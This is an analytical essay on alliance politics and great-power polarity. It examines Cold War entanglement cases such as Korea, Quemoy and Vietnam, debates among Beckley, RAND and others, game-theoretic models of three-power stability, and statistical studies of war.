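American military planners concluded in 1947 that the United States had little strategic interest in Korea. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense line in the Pacific that excluded South Korea and Taiwan. North Korea invaded the South in June. Within a week Truman had committed ground troops to Korea and sent a fleet to the Taiwan Strait.

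The documents from the time that Lind (2016) quotes in *Article Review 52* are less about Korea than about other countries. The National Security Council thought failing to act would have made it much harder to keep allies in Western Europe. Acheson linked South Korea to the safety of Japan, then under American occupation, and thought backing away would be "highly destructive of the power and prestige of the United States".

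Lyndon Johnson made a similar case for fighting in Vietnam, saying that if the United States were driven out, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in its promises. More than 58,000 Americans died in the war. South Vietnam fell in 1975, but the main American alliances survived.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 is the clearest example of such reasoning. Iain Henry, of the Australian National University, reconstructed it from American and Australian archives in *What Allies Want* (2020). Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 but still held Taiwan and some small islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy and Matsu. On 3 September 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy.

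Most of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered Quemoy "important but not essential" to the defence of Taiwan. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the West had just backed down in Indochina, so he wanted to help hold Quemoy even if it had no real bearing on Taiwan's defence. Eisenhower thought Quemoy mattered only psychologically. Even so, Dulles told the British that defending it might require an atomic bomb as a last resort.

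The United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang in December and tried to limit its risks. The treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but was deliberately vague about the offshore islands. Chiang secretly agreed not to attack the mainland without American approval. In January 1955 Washington asked him to evacuate another group of islands, the Tachens, and offered to guarantee Quemoy publicly in return. When Britain objected, Washington offered only a private guarantee. Chiang refused to leave the Tachens, then reluctantly gave way.

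In March Dulles, Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon all spoke publicly of using nuclear weapons. By April Eisenhower had decided not to fight for the two offshore islands. He offered Chiang a division of marines on Taiwan and a partial blockade of the Chinese coast if the Nationalists would withdraw. Although the United States had dictated the terms of its treaty with Chiang, it could not persuade him to leave the islands. The crisis subsided only when the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered direct talks.

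China shelled the islands again in August 1958. By then Chiang had stationed about a third of his army on them, so losing them would have been a disaster for him regardless of the islands' own value. American commanders prepared for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields in case conventional weapons failed. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* uses this crisis to show the limits of vague commitments, which Washington had adopted to avoid being pulled into a war that Taipei caused.

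### How reputation can replace dependence

The loss of Quemoy or South Vietnam could not by itself have justified such risks. A variation on the earlier invented example shows how a concern for reputation might. Suppose each of two superpowers has a strength of 70 and 20 small allies with a strength of 2 each, so the total is again 220. If one ally falls to the rival, its protector's share of the total drops by only 0.9 percentage points. But suppose the protector believes that its other 19 allies might then lose confidence and change sides, taking away another 17.3 points. If fighting would again mean losing 10 points and would save the ally, war looks worthwhile once the protector puts the chance of this wider collapse above 53%. If it expects to lose only 5 points in a short war, a chance of 24% is enough.

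The small ally's own strength hardly affects the result. The superpower fights because of what it believes about its other 19 allies, and that belief may be wrong. Deterrence theorists such as Thomas Schelling thought that breaking one commitment weakens the rest. Jonathan Mercer argued that allies give a state no credit for standing firm because they attribute its firmness to circumstances. Henry argues that allies do watch how their protector treats other allies, but they look for signs that it shares their interests, not that it is loyal to everyone.

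In 1955, Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Japan all feared that the United States would be too loyal to Chiang. Dulles kept warning that a retreat would alarm Japan. But the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the Japanese would probably feel relieved if the islands fell because the United States stood aside. He also warned that using nuclear weapons could push Japan into neutrality. South Korea and the Philippines did want the islands defended, though South Korea's leaders hoped that a wider war would let them resume their own war.

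Fighting for Quemoy could have driven away the allies Washington wanted to impress. Henry accepts that one crisis cannot establish a general rule. It is still strong evidence against the domino theory, the idea that one loss would set off a chain of others, because several of the countries expected to fall were asking for a retreat. Their advice also changed American policy, even though the United States depended little on them materially. It did not need British forces to defend Taiwan, but it dropped its public guarantee of Quemoy to keep British support.

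### Structure or misperception

Waltz traced such overreaction to the two-power system, while Christensen and Snyder blamed mistaken beliefs and domestic politics. Waltz's explanation implies that both superpowers should keep overreacting for as long as there are only two of them, whatever their domestic politics, whereas Christensen and Snyder's implies that policy should change when beliefs or politics change.

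Some evidence supports each explanation. The Soviet Union had no free elections or free press, yet it too spent heavily on distant clients and sent its army into Afghanistan in 1979, which suggests a cause that the two rivals shared. But American policy also changed while the number of superpowers stayed the same. The United States reversed its policy towards Korea between January and June 1950, and it let South Vietnam fall in 1975 after fighting for it for eight years.

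Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* (1996) offers a domestic political explanation for part of this record. Truman needed public support for an expensive strategy centred on Europe, and he could not easily win it while appearing to give up on Asia. That would help explain why his government took a harder line in Asia than it thought American interests required.

Waltz's theory explains why the superpowers paid attention to small countries, but it does little to explain which ones they would fight for. Waltz wrote in 1979 that the United States could tolerate failure in Vietnam because the outcome mattered little to the balance between the superpowers. On that view, Vietnam shows how secure a superpower is, but also that a secure state may fight a long war it does not need, which is a problem for the view that security produces restraint.

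### How small allies bargain

Small allies could also exploit the superpowers' fears. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the American political scientist Robert Keohane described three ways weak allies got so much out of the United States. They could negotiate with the American government in the usual way. They could work with parts of it, such as the armed services or the CIA, that wanted their bases or cooperation and would argue their case in Washington. They could also appeal to Congress and the public through sympathetic groups.

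Portugal's Azores bases illustrate the second channel. In 1961 the Kennedy administration criticized Portuguese rule in Angola, but the American military wanted to keep using the bases, and the lease was due to expire at the end of 1962. The administration softened its criticism. Portugal was far too weak to affect the balance between the superpowers, but it controlled bases that a powerful part of the American government wanted.

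An ally can also bargain by making trouble. In June 1953 Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, opposed the armistice that the United States was negotiating, and released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners to try to wreck it. American officials had considered removing him from power. Instead, they gave him a defence treaty and economic aid in return for his promise not to obstruct the armistice. Chiang's garrisons on Quemoy and Matsu gave him similar leverage, because they made it harder for Washington to abandon him.

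Small allies won money, promises and delay more often than control over American strategy. Rhee got his treaty but not his war to unify Korea, and Chiang never got American support for an invasion of the mainland. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *Toward a Phenomenology of the U.S. Alliance System* (2022) goes further than Keohane and describes most current American alliances as "Trojan" alliances, in which the stronger partner's power ends up serving the weaker one. These cases suggest that this is too strong as a general description.

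### Badly coordinated alliances

In *Worse Than a Monolith* (2011), Christensen argued that a divided alliance can be more dangerous than a united one, although Cold War leaders in Washington worried about a united communist bloc. Members of a divided alliance send confusing warnings and may compete to prove how militant they are, both of which make it harder for an opponent to deter them or reach a settlement.

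Both sides had this trouble in Korea. In early 1950 the United States had not settled what part Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would play in its defences, which encouraged Stalin's belief that it would stay out. Stalin told Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, that he also needed Mao Zedong's consent. China was not ready to fight when the invasion began. In early October it warned that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea, but Washington did not believe the warning. If the communist states had planned together, Chinese forces might have been visible in Korea early enough to make the Americans stop at the old border.

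By the mid-1960s, China and the Soviet Union were rivals for the leadership of the communist world. Each risked losing standing if it looked less committed to North Vietnam than the other, and China denounced Soviet interest in negotiations. North Vietnam received weapons from both and was under little pressure to compromise.

This was not chain-ganging, because neither communist power depended on North Vietnam for its survival. Stalin had behaved much as Waltz would expect of a superpower when he kept Soviet ground troops out of Korea and left most of the fighting to China. But he and his successors could not control China as the United States had controlled Britain in 1956, because China was large enough to compete for followers.

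### Counting American entanglements

The cases so far are famous, so they may be unusual. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined all 188 militarized disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010, meaning incidents in which a state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted entanglement only where an alliance dragged the United States into a conflict against its national interest.

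He found possible evidence of this in 18 disputes, slightly under 10% of the total, from five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thought the evidence was mixed even there, because the United States had other reasons to act or limited what it did for its allies. In four cases, allies kept the United States from escalating. In another seven, the United States broke a commitment, held back an ally, or both. He blamed America's military failures mainly on "self-entrapment", the political scientist Richard Betts's term for leaders' habit of defining the national interest too broadly.

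Lind mainly criticizes Beckley's definition of entanglement. If American leaders come to see keeping their allies' trust as a national interest in itself, a war fought for that trust will count as self-interested and be left out of the total. Beckley found that officials had argued for fighting in Vietnam to reassure Japan and NATO, but he dismissed this reasoning as illogical because those allies did not want the war. Lind replies that such self-entrapment is one way alliances entangle their members.

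She also points out that Beckley closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes and not the other 170, which included Korea and the crises over Berlin and Cuba. On Cuba, she cites Daryl Press's finding that Kennedy's advisers thought inaction would destroy their credibility over Berlin. A simple count also doesn't measure the size of the exceptions, so the rule that alliances rarely entangle is less reassuring if those exceptions include Vietnam.

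Lind is right about the definition, but her own definition is hard to apply. Leaders who want a war for other reasons may talk about credibility because it persuades people, so finding the word in a document does not show that the war would have been avoided without the alliance. She concedes that her counter-examples do not settle the matter. She also notes that the method misses crises in which the United States stayed out, but those crises would support Beckley's argument, since they would be evidence that the country can keep its freedom of action.

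Lind also argues that Beckley's evidence may not be a guide to other periods, because most of it comes from the Cold War, when theory predicts little entanglement. Beckley's five conflicts slightly support this argument. Two began in the 44 years from 1948 to 1991, and three in the next 19 years, when the United States was the only superpower. But five cases are too few to establish a trend, and Vietnam, one of the two Cold War cases, was far deadlier for Americans than the other four conflicts combined.

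RAND's 2021 review of the research is less reassuring than Beckley's account. It concludes that entanglement contributed to three American wars and two conflicts short of war.

| Conflict | Beckley | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | No entanglement | Entanglement contributed |
| Vietnam | Mixed evidence | Entanglement contributed |
| Taiwan Strait | Mixed evidence for 1954 and 1995–96 | Entanglement contributed to two conflicts |
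| Bosnia and Kosovo | Mixed evidence | Not in its main findings |
| Libya, 2011 | After the period studied | Entanglement contributed |

Much of the difference comes from the questions they asked. Beckley asked whether alliances had overridden American interests, while RAND's researchers asked whether alliances had contributed to a decision that also had other causes. RAND counts concern for reputation and the adoption of an ally's interests as forms of entanglement. It also includes partners without a treaty, such as South Korea in 1950. Beckley's data end before the war in Libya. Neither Beckley nor RAND claims that an ally alone caused any of these wars.

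RAND's list weakens the strong claim that superpowers act alone, since the Korean and Vietnam wars took place when there were only two superpowers. But the list does not support chain-ganging as an explanation for those wars, because the defeat of South Korea or South Vietnam would not have crippled the United States.

### Why entrapment is rarer than entanglement

RAND's researchers found no case in which an ally's reckless conduct had entrapped the United States in a war. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) had offered an explanation, which is that states can foresee the danger of a reckless ally and write their treaties to limit it. If a treaty covers only unprovoked attacks, an ally that provokes one has no claim to help, and its protector can refuse without seeming to break its word. Such a treaty gives less protection against entanglement, because an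 ally may be attacked without provoking it, and the treaty would then require its protector to help.

The American treaties in Asia fit this reasoning. The Senate approved the treaty with South Korea on the understanding that it covered only an external armed attack, so Rhee could not use it to start a war of unification. Chiang had to give his secret promise about the mainland. Engelsberg Ideas' *Eisenhower’s lessons in alliance management* describes how American planners also avoided binding commitments to Australia and New Zealand, whose regional pact, SEATO, had no equivalent of NATO's Article 5. More recently, Russia stayed out when Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, arguing that its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory.

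Peh and colleagues describe stronger allies as generally more wary of entrapment than of abandonment. Stronger allies are also better placed to insist on protective terms. Kim's later book, *The Supply Side of Security*, treats alliances as contracts in a market shaped by the number of countries that can supply security. This implies that polarity affects the terms of alliances. A small state with only two possible protectors, one of them hostile, has to accept most of what it is offered, but if there were five it could look for one that set fewer conditions.

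The absence of entrapment in war is partly luck, though. Chiang's decision to pack the offshore islands with troops could have produced a clear case of entrapment in 1958 if China had invaded. Treaty conditions also offer no protection when the United States helps a country with which it has no treaty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reconsidering the U.S. Record on Its Alliances* (2021) reports Mira Rapp-Hooper's finding in *Shields of the Republic* that the United States fought almost all its wars since 1945 alongside countries that were not treaty allies. Armbruster and Friedman, who want fewer American commitments, reach a similar view from the opposite political direction in *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?* (2022). They argue that "quasi-allies", which receive substantial American help without a formal pledge, entangle the United States and encourage risk-taking.

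This comparison probably overstates the danger of informal ties. If treaties deter attacks, formal allies will need defending less often, so most wars will involve other countries even if Washington feels no more obliged to them. Some cases are also hard to classify. South Vietnam was not a member of SEATO, but a protocol to the treaty extended protection to its territory, and the Johnson administration cited the treaty as a legal basis for the war.

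### American alliances in 2025 and 2026

Whether the Cold War record applies today depends partly on how many great powers there are now, and scholars disagree about that. In the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), Øystein Tunsjø is cited as thinking the world is bipolar because no third state is close to the United States and China. Barry Posen has argued that it is moving towards a long period of multipolarity, while Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth reject both descriptions. *Assumption Testing* itself favours "unbalanced multipolarity", in which a few states lead but power is spreading to many others, though it finds the case for bipolarity much stronger in the Indo-Pacific than globally. American leaders have been inconsistent too. In January 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke of a return to a world of several great powers, but in October Donald Trump called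 his meeting with Xi Jinping "the G2".

Whether the system now has two great powers depends heavily on the measure. The International Monetary Fund estimated output in 2025 at about $30 trillion for the United States and $19 trillion for China, with no other state much above $5 trillion. If a two-power system needs two states far stronger than any other, these figures support Tunsjø's view. Beckley prefers to multiply total output by output per person, to allow for the costs of supporting a large population. On the same estimates, his measure would make the United States about ten times as powerful as China and put China roughly level with Germany, though few governments in Asia plan their defences on that basis.

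Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applied Christensen and Snyder's theory to America's allies in the region. Richey expected rivalry between the United States and China to leave these allies less room to avoid taking sides. Because defence has the advantage there, Richey thought they would be more likely to leave the fighting to others than to rush into a war. But this prediction depends on the region being multipolar. If it has only two poles, Christensen and Snyder's figure predicts neither buck-passing nor chain-ganging. They had also warned that the figure was less suited to places where sea and air power dominate.

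Events in 2025 gave Richey some support. The *Financial Times* reported in July that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, was pressing Japan and Australia to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan. Australia's government declined to commit in advance. Washington was seeking from its allies the kind of firm promises that small allies had usually sought from it during the Cold War.

The United States probably needs its Asian allies more than it once did. By most estimates, China's economy is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was, and a war over Taiwan would take place close to Chinese bases and far from American ones. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham concluded from 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that American fighter aircraft could not take part effectively without bases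 in Japan. The United States also builds very few large commercial ships, while South Korea and Japan build most of those that China does not. In its National Security Strategy of November 2025, the American government accepted that its forces could not defend the island chain from Japan to the Philippines by themselves, and should not have to.

Some of this dependence is old, since American forces also relied on Japanese bases in the Korean War. Without the bases, the United States could lose a war over Taiwan, but its own territory would not be open to conquest, whereas the fall of France in 1914 might have exposed Russia to conquest. If the United States decided not to fight for Taiwan, it would need Japan much less.

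The strategy of 2025 also used the phrase "flexible realism", which Engelsberg Ideas compares with the reluctance of Eisenhower's planners to limit their options. RAND's *Balancing Act* suggests looking at how allies responded to limited American withdrawals during the Cold War to see what might happen if Washington reduces its forces. It warns that those cases may not be a guide to more drastic changes.

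The United States still sometimes restrains its allies. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow its forces to fight. China responded with economic penalties. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump, after speaking to Xi, had advised Takaichi to ease tensions. Japan's government denied that he had told her not to provoke China.

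## Why three, four and ten powers are different cases

A great power's position changes a good deal as the number of powers rises, even when there are already more than two. The argument about allies usually rests on a comparison of two great powers with several, as if four, six and ten powers all behaved alike. Any two of three powers can combine against the third, whereas in a system of ten, each ally supplies so little of its side's strength that saving one may not be worth a war.

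Waltz recognized some of these differences in 1979, when he wrote that two powers in a system of three can easily gang up on the third, divide what it owns and leave a bipolar world. He therefore considered four the lowest acceptable number for a multipolar system. Four powers can divide two against two, and a power attacked by two others still has a possible partner. Some writers preferred five, because a fifth power can stay out of both camps and then join the weaker one, as Britain supposedly did in Europe. Waltz doubted that anyone could count on such a balancer, which has to be strong enough to change the outcome and willing to help the weaker side regardless of that side's aims.

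Three powers can form two opposing sides in three ways, four in seven and ten in 511, so governments have more to keep track of as the number of powers grows. Waltz thought these complications mounted quickly, but he saw no further threshold beyond five, such as a change in kind between seven powers and eight.

His thresholds concern whether the powers can balance one another, not how much each needs its allies. Among the numbers he considered workable, a single ally matters most when there are four powers, because each of four equal powers holds a quarter of their combined power. A world of four can therefore preserve its members better than a world of three and still be dangerous for a state with a reckless ally.

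### Three powers

If there are three great powers, each with a strength of 10, two of them can join forces and have 20 against 10, leaving the third with no other great power to turn to. This possibility worried Waltz. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) argues that it makes systems with exactly three great powers, called tripolar systems, more prone to great-power war than any others. The three watch one another as tensely as two superpowers would, but none can match a hostile pair alone. They also know exactly who might threaten them, so they lack the uncertainty that may make governments cautious when there are many powers.

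Motin draws on the American political scientist Randall Schweller, whose *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) is the best-known study of tripolarity. In one of its examples, three powers, A, B and C, have strengths of 9, 6 and 3. Any two can attack the third and divide its strength in proportion to their own. The table gives exact shares, which Motin rounds to whole numbers.

| Winning pair | Strengths before the war | Strengths afterwards |
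|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 15 against 3 | A 10.8, B 7.2 |
| A and C defeat B | 12 against 6 | A 13.5, C 4.5 |
| B and C defeat A | 9 against 9 | B 12, C 6 |

Motin concludes that B and C should ally against A. If C helps A, it will face a survivor three times its size, but if it helps B, the survivor will be only twice its size. The conclusion is sensible, but the example makes the choice look easier than it is. B and C together only equal A, so they cannot count on the victory shown in the table. A was also already three times C's size before the war. Helping A leaves that ratio unchanged but removes B, the only state that could have protected C later.

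China's Three Kingdoms period, one of Motin's three historical cases, shows both the attraction and the weakness of an alliance between the two weaker powers. Shu and Wu usually worked together against Wei, the strongest of the three states. But in 219 Wu seized territory from Shu while Shu's army was fighting in the north. Shu attacked Wu in revenge and lost, and the two then renewed their alliance. When Wei conquered Shu in 263, Wu first sent troops to help Shu and then tried to take some of its land. This fits another of Motin's claims, that when one of three powers collapses, the other two race to seize what they can. Wei's successor conquered Wu in 280.

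Motin's other cases come from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from sixth-century China. All three cases have a clear first, second and third power, so they cannot show how three equal powers would behave.

Scholars disagree about whether there is a more recent case of three great powers. Schweller counted Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles from 1936 through the Second World War. He also thought it mattered whether a power wanted to overturn the existing order or keep it. Gideon Rose, in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reviewed his book with others that combine the distribution of power with conditions inside states. On Schweller's count, the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin looks like two poles dividing the land between them while the third was an ocean away. Motin objects that Schweller's own figures for military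 power in 1940 also put France among the leading powers. If Schweller is right, the 1930s are a poor example of buck-passing among many near-equals, though Christensen and Snyder used them as one.

Motin also considers today's world tripolar, divided among China, Russia and the United States, and expects Russia to side with China against the stronger United States. Russia qualifies mainly through its nuclear arsenal, its large army and an arms industry that can supply them. Its economy is far smaller than those of the other two, so a count based on Waltz's full list of capabilities might well leave it out.

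### Why attackers may spare their victim

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reached a much more favourable view of three powers. In Wagner's game-theoretic model, systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and a system of three is the most stable in one well-defined sense. Stability here means that the states survive. In the simplest version of the model, total resources are fixed, conquerors can use what they capture, and a state with more than half the total can defeat all the others. Each state can see what the others have already done before it chooses.

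In the earlier example of three powers with 10 units of resources each, suppose A and B attack C. C can put all its effort into fighting B and let A advance unopposed. As A takes over C's resources, its total approaches 15, half of all resources. If A passed that point, it could defeat B as well, so B has to stop attacking C and help C instead. C survives with roughly 5, though the actual amount depends on how fast A can absorb what it captures and how long B needs to switch sides. Wagner suggests the American–Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany as a possible example of attackers coming into conflict over their victim.

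The victim survives because its attackers cannot trust each other under anarchy. If A and B could bind themselves to take 5 each, they would both end with 15 and C would disappear. Wagner therefore finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable.

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) analyzed the problem with cooperative game theory, which studies the coalitions that players would form. They assumed that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. They also distinguished a weaker kind of stability, in which no state disappears, from a stronger kind, in which no resources change hands.

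In this model, a state survives if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one, meaning one with more than half of all resources. Suppose four states hold 40, 35, 20 and 5 percent of resources. Any two of the larger three have a majority, and the smallest state can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The others can divide it up because none of them will ever need it. The state with 20 percent is safer, although it has only half the resources of the largest, because each of the two larger states might need it against the other.

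A threatened state can also protect itself by giving up part of what it has. In the example with three powers that have 10 each, C could hand 5 to A before any fighting starts. A would then have exactly half of the total, and B and C would have to stay together to keep it from getting more. Wagner mentions this in a note and adds that it works only if B cannot respond to the offer, because otherwise B and C would both prefer to unite against A.

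In these models, a state with exactly half of all resources can end the redistribution, because it cannot defeat the others combined and they cannot defeat it. Schweller's example of 9, 6 and 3 meets this condition, since A has 9 of the 18 units. Motin uses the same figures to show how three powers divide their victims, but in a model of this kind they would produce no conquest. Wagner also found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal.

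Wagner finds that only some distributions of power bring peace among three powers, so Motin overstates this result in describing Wagner as arguing that three-power systems are inherently peaceful. In the example with three equal powers, one of them, C, survives but loses half its strength. Three powers could fight often and still all survive, so Motin's claim about war does not directly contradict Wagner's claim about stability.

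The models are less helpful about small allies. In the earlier 220-unit world, a superpower of 100 would have a majority if it won over both allies of 10, so each ally is essential by Niou and Ordeshook's test. In the model, a side with 120 units is certain to defeat one with 100, but Waltz expected a superpower to make up such a gap by its own efforts. Real wars are less predictable than that, and nuclear weapons make a small majority worth even less.

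### When a third state waits, balances or joins the stronger side

Chapter 5 of Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) examines the choice a third state faces when one state attacks another. The third state can wait, help the victim or join the attacker. Helping the stronger side makes victory more likely but leaves the third state with a more powerful partner afterwards. Helping the weaker side is riskier but leaves the third state in a better position if they win. Waiting avoids the losses of the first war, but the third state may later have to face the winner alone.

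Powell found no general tendency to balance. Whether a state balances depends partly on whether allied forces are stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. An example much cruder than Powell's model shows why. Suppose Eastland, with a strength of 50, attacks Southland, which has 30. Northland has 20 and must decide what to do. The winners divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own, and if Northland is on the losing side, it loses everything.

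In the first row of the table, a side's chance of victory is its share of the strength in the war. In the other two rows, each side's chance is proportional to the square of its strength, so joining forces brings an extra advantage. The figures are Northland's expected strength at the end, before subtracting losses from fighting.

| | Join Eastland | Help Southland | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces simply add up | 20 | 20 | 20 |
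| Joining forces brings an advantage, and the survivors then keep the peace | 24.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Joining forces brings an advantage, and the survivors then fight each other | 11.7 | 15.4 | 5.9 |

When forces simply add up, Northland gains nothing on average by joining either side, so it should wait and avoid the losses. If joining forces brings an advantage, Northland should join the attacker if it expects peace afterwards and help the victim if it expects another war. All three cases have three equally strong powers, yet Northland's best policy differs in each. The number of powers is therefore not enough to predict which side a state will take, even when its leaders calculate perfectly.

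In the examples so far, strength passes between countries only through conquest or payment. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) develops a bargaining model for any number of countries in which military strength also shifts over time, partly by chance. The model has complete information, so no country goes to war because it has misjudged another's strength or willingness to fight.

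War can still make sense in such a setting for much the same reason as in Copeland's theory of declining powers. A rising state could promise to leave its rival alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. A third state can make an early attack less urgent because it might later help contain the rising state. A two-country model cannot include this effect or Copeland's point that bystanders may gain from a long war.

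### The case for more powers

In 1964, the year Waltz published his first defence of bipolarity, Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They defined stability as the likelihood that a system would keep its essential features, with no state dominating, most states surviving and no large-scale war. They thought that more independent powers would generally make a system more stable.

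One argument is based on the number of pairs of powers, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* powers. The more pairs there are, the more likely it is that two states that quarrel over one matter will need each other on another. A state might dispute a border with a neighbour and still want its trade, or its help against a third state. Such cross-cutting ties give both sides a reason to keep a quarrel limited. Two rival superpowers have fewer of these ties because they oppose each other in almost every dispute.

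If a government divides its attention evenly among the other powers, each gets 1/(*n* − 1) of it.

| Great powers | Pairs | Share of attention for each other power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 45 | 11.1% |

Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a government must give a rival a minimum amount of attention before a quarrel can grow into armed conflict. As the number of powers rises, fewer rivals will receive that much. By the same reasoning, a larger number of powers might slow an arms race. If one of two powers adds 30 divisions, its rival has to assume that all 30 are meant for it. If one of four powers adds 30, each of the others might assume that only ten are meant for it, although the first power could send all 30 against one of them.

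Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In 1979 he used the formula for pairs, which gives three pairs among three powers and 45 among ten, to show how quickly bargaining becomes harder as powers are added. He also considered scattered attention a danger, because a government watching nine others may miss the one preparing to attack. Deutsch and Singer worried mainly about quarrels that escalate because two rivals are preoccupied with each other, while Waltz worried more about aggressors whom nobody stops. Adding powers could make such escalation less likely but unchecked aggression more likely.

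Deutsch and Singer's own formulas show that their argument depends heavily on the minimum amount of attention. Suppose two powers that watch only each other have a 10% chance of war in a given period, and that this risk falls in proportion to attention. With four powers, each pair's risk is 3.3%, but there are six pairs, so the chance of at least one war is about 18%. With ten powers, each pair's risk is 1.1%, but there are 45 pairs, so the chance is about 40%. The total risk rises because the number of pairs grows faster than the attention for each pair shrinks. More powers reduce the total risk only if wars become much rarer once attention drops below some level.

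It is hard to say what that level is. If it were 10%, a government that divided its attention evenly among the other powers would not fall below it until there were twelve powers in all, and Waltz never counted more than eight. Governments also do not divide their attention evenly. In 1914, Austria-Hungary's leaders were preoccupied with Serbia, which was not a great power.

Alliances weaken the argument further because Deutsch and Singer counted independent actors. Eight powers form 28 pairs, but if they stand in two tight blocs of four, each power has less freedom to settle a quarrel with the other bloc on its own. The system can then lose much of the flexibility that was supposed to make it safer. Deutsch and Singer also thought that even systems of many powers would eventually destroy themselves, though more slowly than a tightly divided two-power system. They hoped that a move towards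 more powers in the 1960s, together with a slower spread of nuclear weapons, would allow time to find a more dependable basis for world order.

### More wars begun, fewer wars joined

The earlier calculation of when to join an ally's war also works for any even number *n* of equal powers split into two equal blocs. A bloc that loses one ally to the other side loses 1/*n* of the system's power. As before, fighting brings a loss of 10, and an ally without help has a 0.9 chance of falling. The last column assumes that each power independently has a 5% chance of starting a war in a given period.

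| Equal powers | Cost if an ally changes sides | Expected cost of standing aside | Chance of collapse above which joining pays | Chance that at least one power starts a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 22.5 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 15 | 0.60 | 26% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | None | 40% |

With two powers, the chance that at least one starts a war is about 10%. As the number rises from four to ten, wars begin more often, but each power has less reason to join one. At ten, a power loses less by standing aside than by fighting, even though its ally will probably fall.

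These two effects do not cancel out. If every ally follows this calculation, any war among four, six or eight powers draws in all of them, and the chance of a general war rises from 19% with four powers to 34% with eight. With ten powers, the allies stay out and the war remains limited. On these figures, eight is the most dangerous number, and both two and ten are safer. The sudden change between eight and ten depends on the exact numbers, since a fighting loss of 12 would keep allies out at eight as well. But the example shows that the danger of a general war need not rise or fall steadily as powers are added.

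The fading motive to join depends on the assumption that each state that fights loses a fixed 10. Suppose instead that the allies in a bloc share a total loss of 20 equally. In a world of four powers, each of the two members still loses 10. In a world of ten, each of the five members loses only 4, less than the expected loss of 9 from standing aside, so joining is the better choice.

A larger bloc also gives each member more reason to leave the fighting to others. In the ten-power world, the endangered ally has four partners, and each may hope that the other three will be enough. If those three would cut the chance of collapse from 0.9 to 0.3, the fourth partner's expected loss would be 3 if it stayed out and 4 if it fought. All four can reason this way, and then nobody helps. Christensen and Snyder's figure puts every multipolar system in the same row, but this example suggests that buck-passing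 could become more common as blocs grow, even when leaders think attack is easy.

The 5% chance of starting a war is also unlikely to stay the same. A power that expects its victim's allies to stay out has less to fear from attacking, so the figure may be too low for a world of ten powers and too high for a world of eight in which any attack brings in everyone. Powers also do not decide independently. Once one war has begun, another power may take advantage of the distraction, as Japan did in 1940 when it moved into northern Indochina after Germany had defeated France.

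## What the statistics show about the number of powers, alliances and the spread of war

Since the 1960s, political scientists have compiled data sets on two centuries of wars and treaties, which let researchers test parts of the argument about allies on more than a few famous crises. The main collection is the Correlates of War project, which covers wars, alliances and military capabilities since 1816. Researchers have used it to test whether the number of great powers affects war, whether allies join each other's wars and whether they keep their promises.

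### The number of powers and the size of wars

Great-power wars are rare, which limits what any of these studies can show. Levy's *War and Peace*, a review of research on war, reports an average of one a decade over the past five centuries, with a marked decline over time. Levy counts three in the twentieth century and "arguably none" since 1945. The obvious doubtful case is Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other, but that was a great-power war only if China was already a great power in 1950.

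J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an early test in 1972. They measured how unequally military and economic capabilities were divided among the great powers between 1820 and 1965, and compared this with the amount of war in nation-months (one state at war for one month). When a few powers held most of the capabilities, there was less war in the twentieth century, as Waltz would expect, but more in the nineteenth.

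Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, used their data but separated two things often called "bipolar", the concentration of power in two states and the division of the great powers into two blocs. He measured both every five years or so from 1815 to 1965 and compared them with the wars of the following five years. To measure blocs, he divided the number of separate camps by the number of great powers. Six powers with no defence pacts would score 1, and six powers in two blocs of three would score 0.33.

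The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Wayman gives twentieth-century examples of all four combinations.

| | Loose alignments | Two tight blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Several strong powers | Europe between the First World War and Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| Two dominant powers | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

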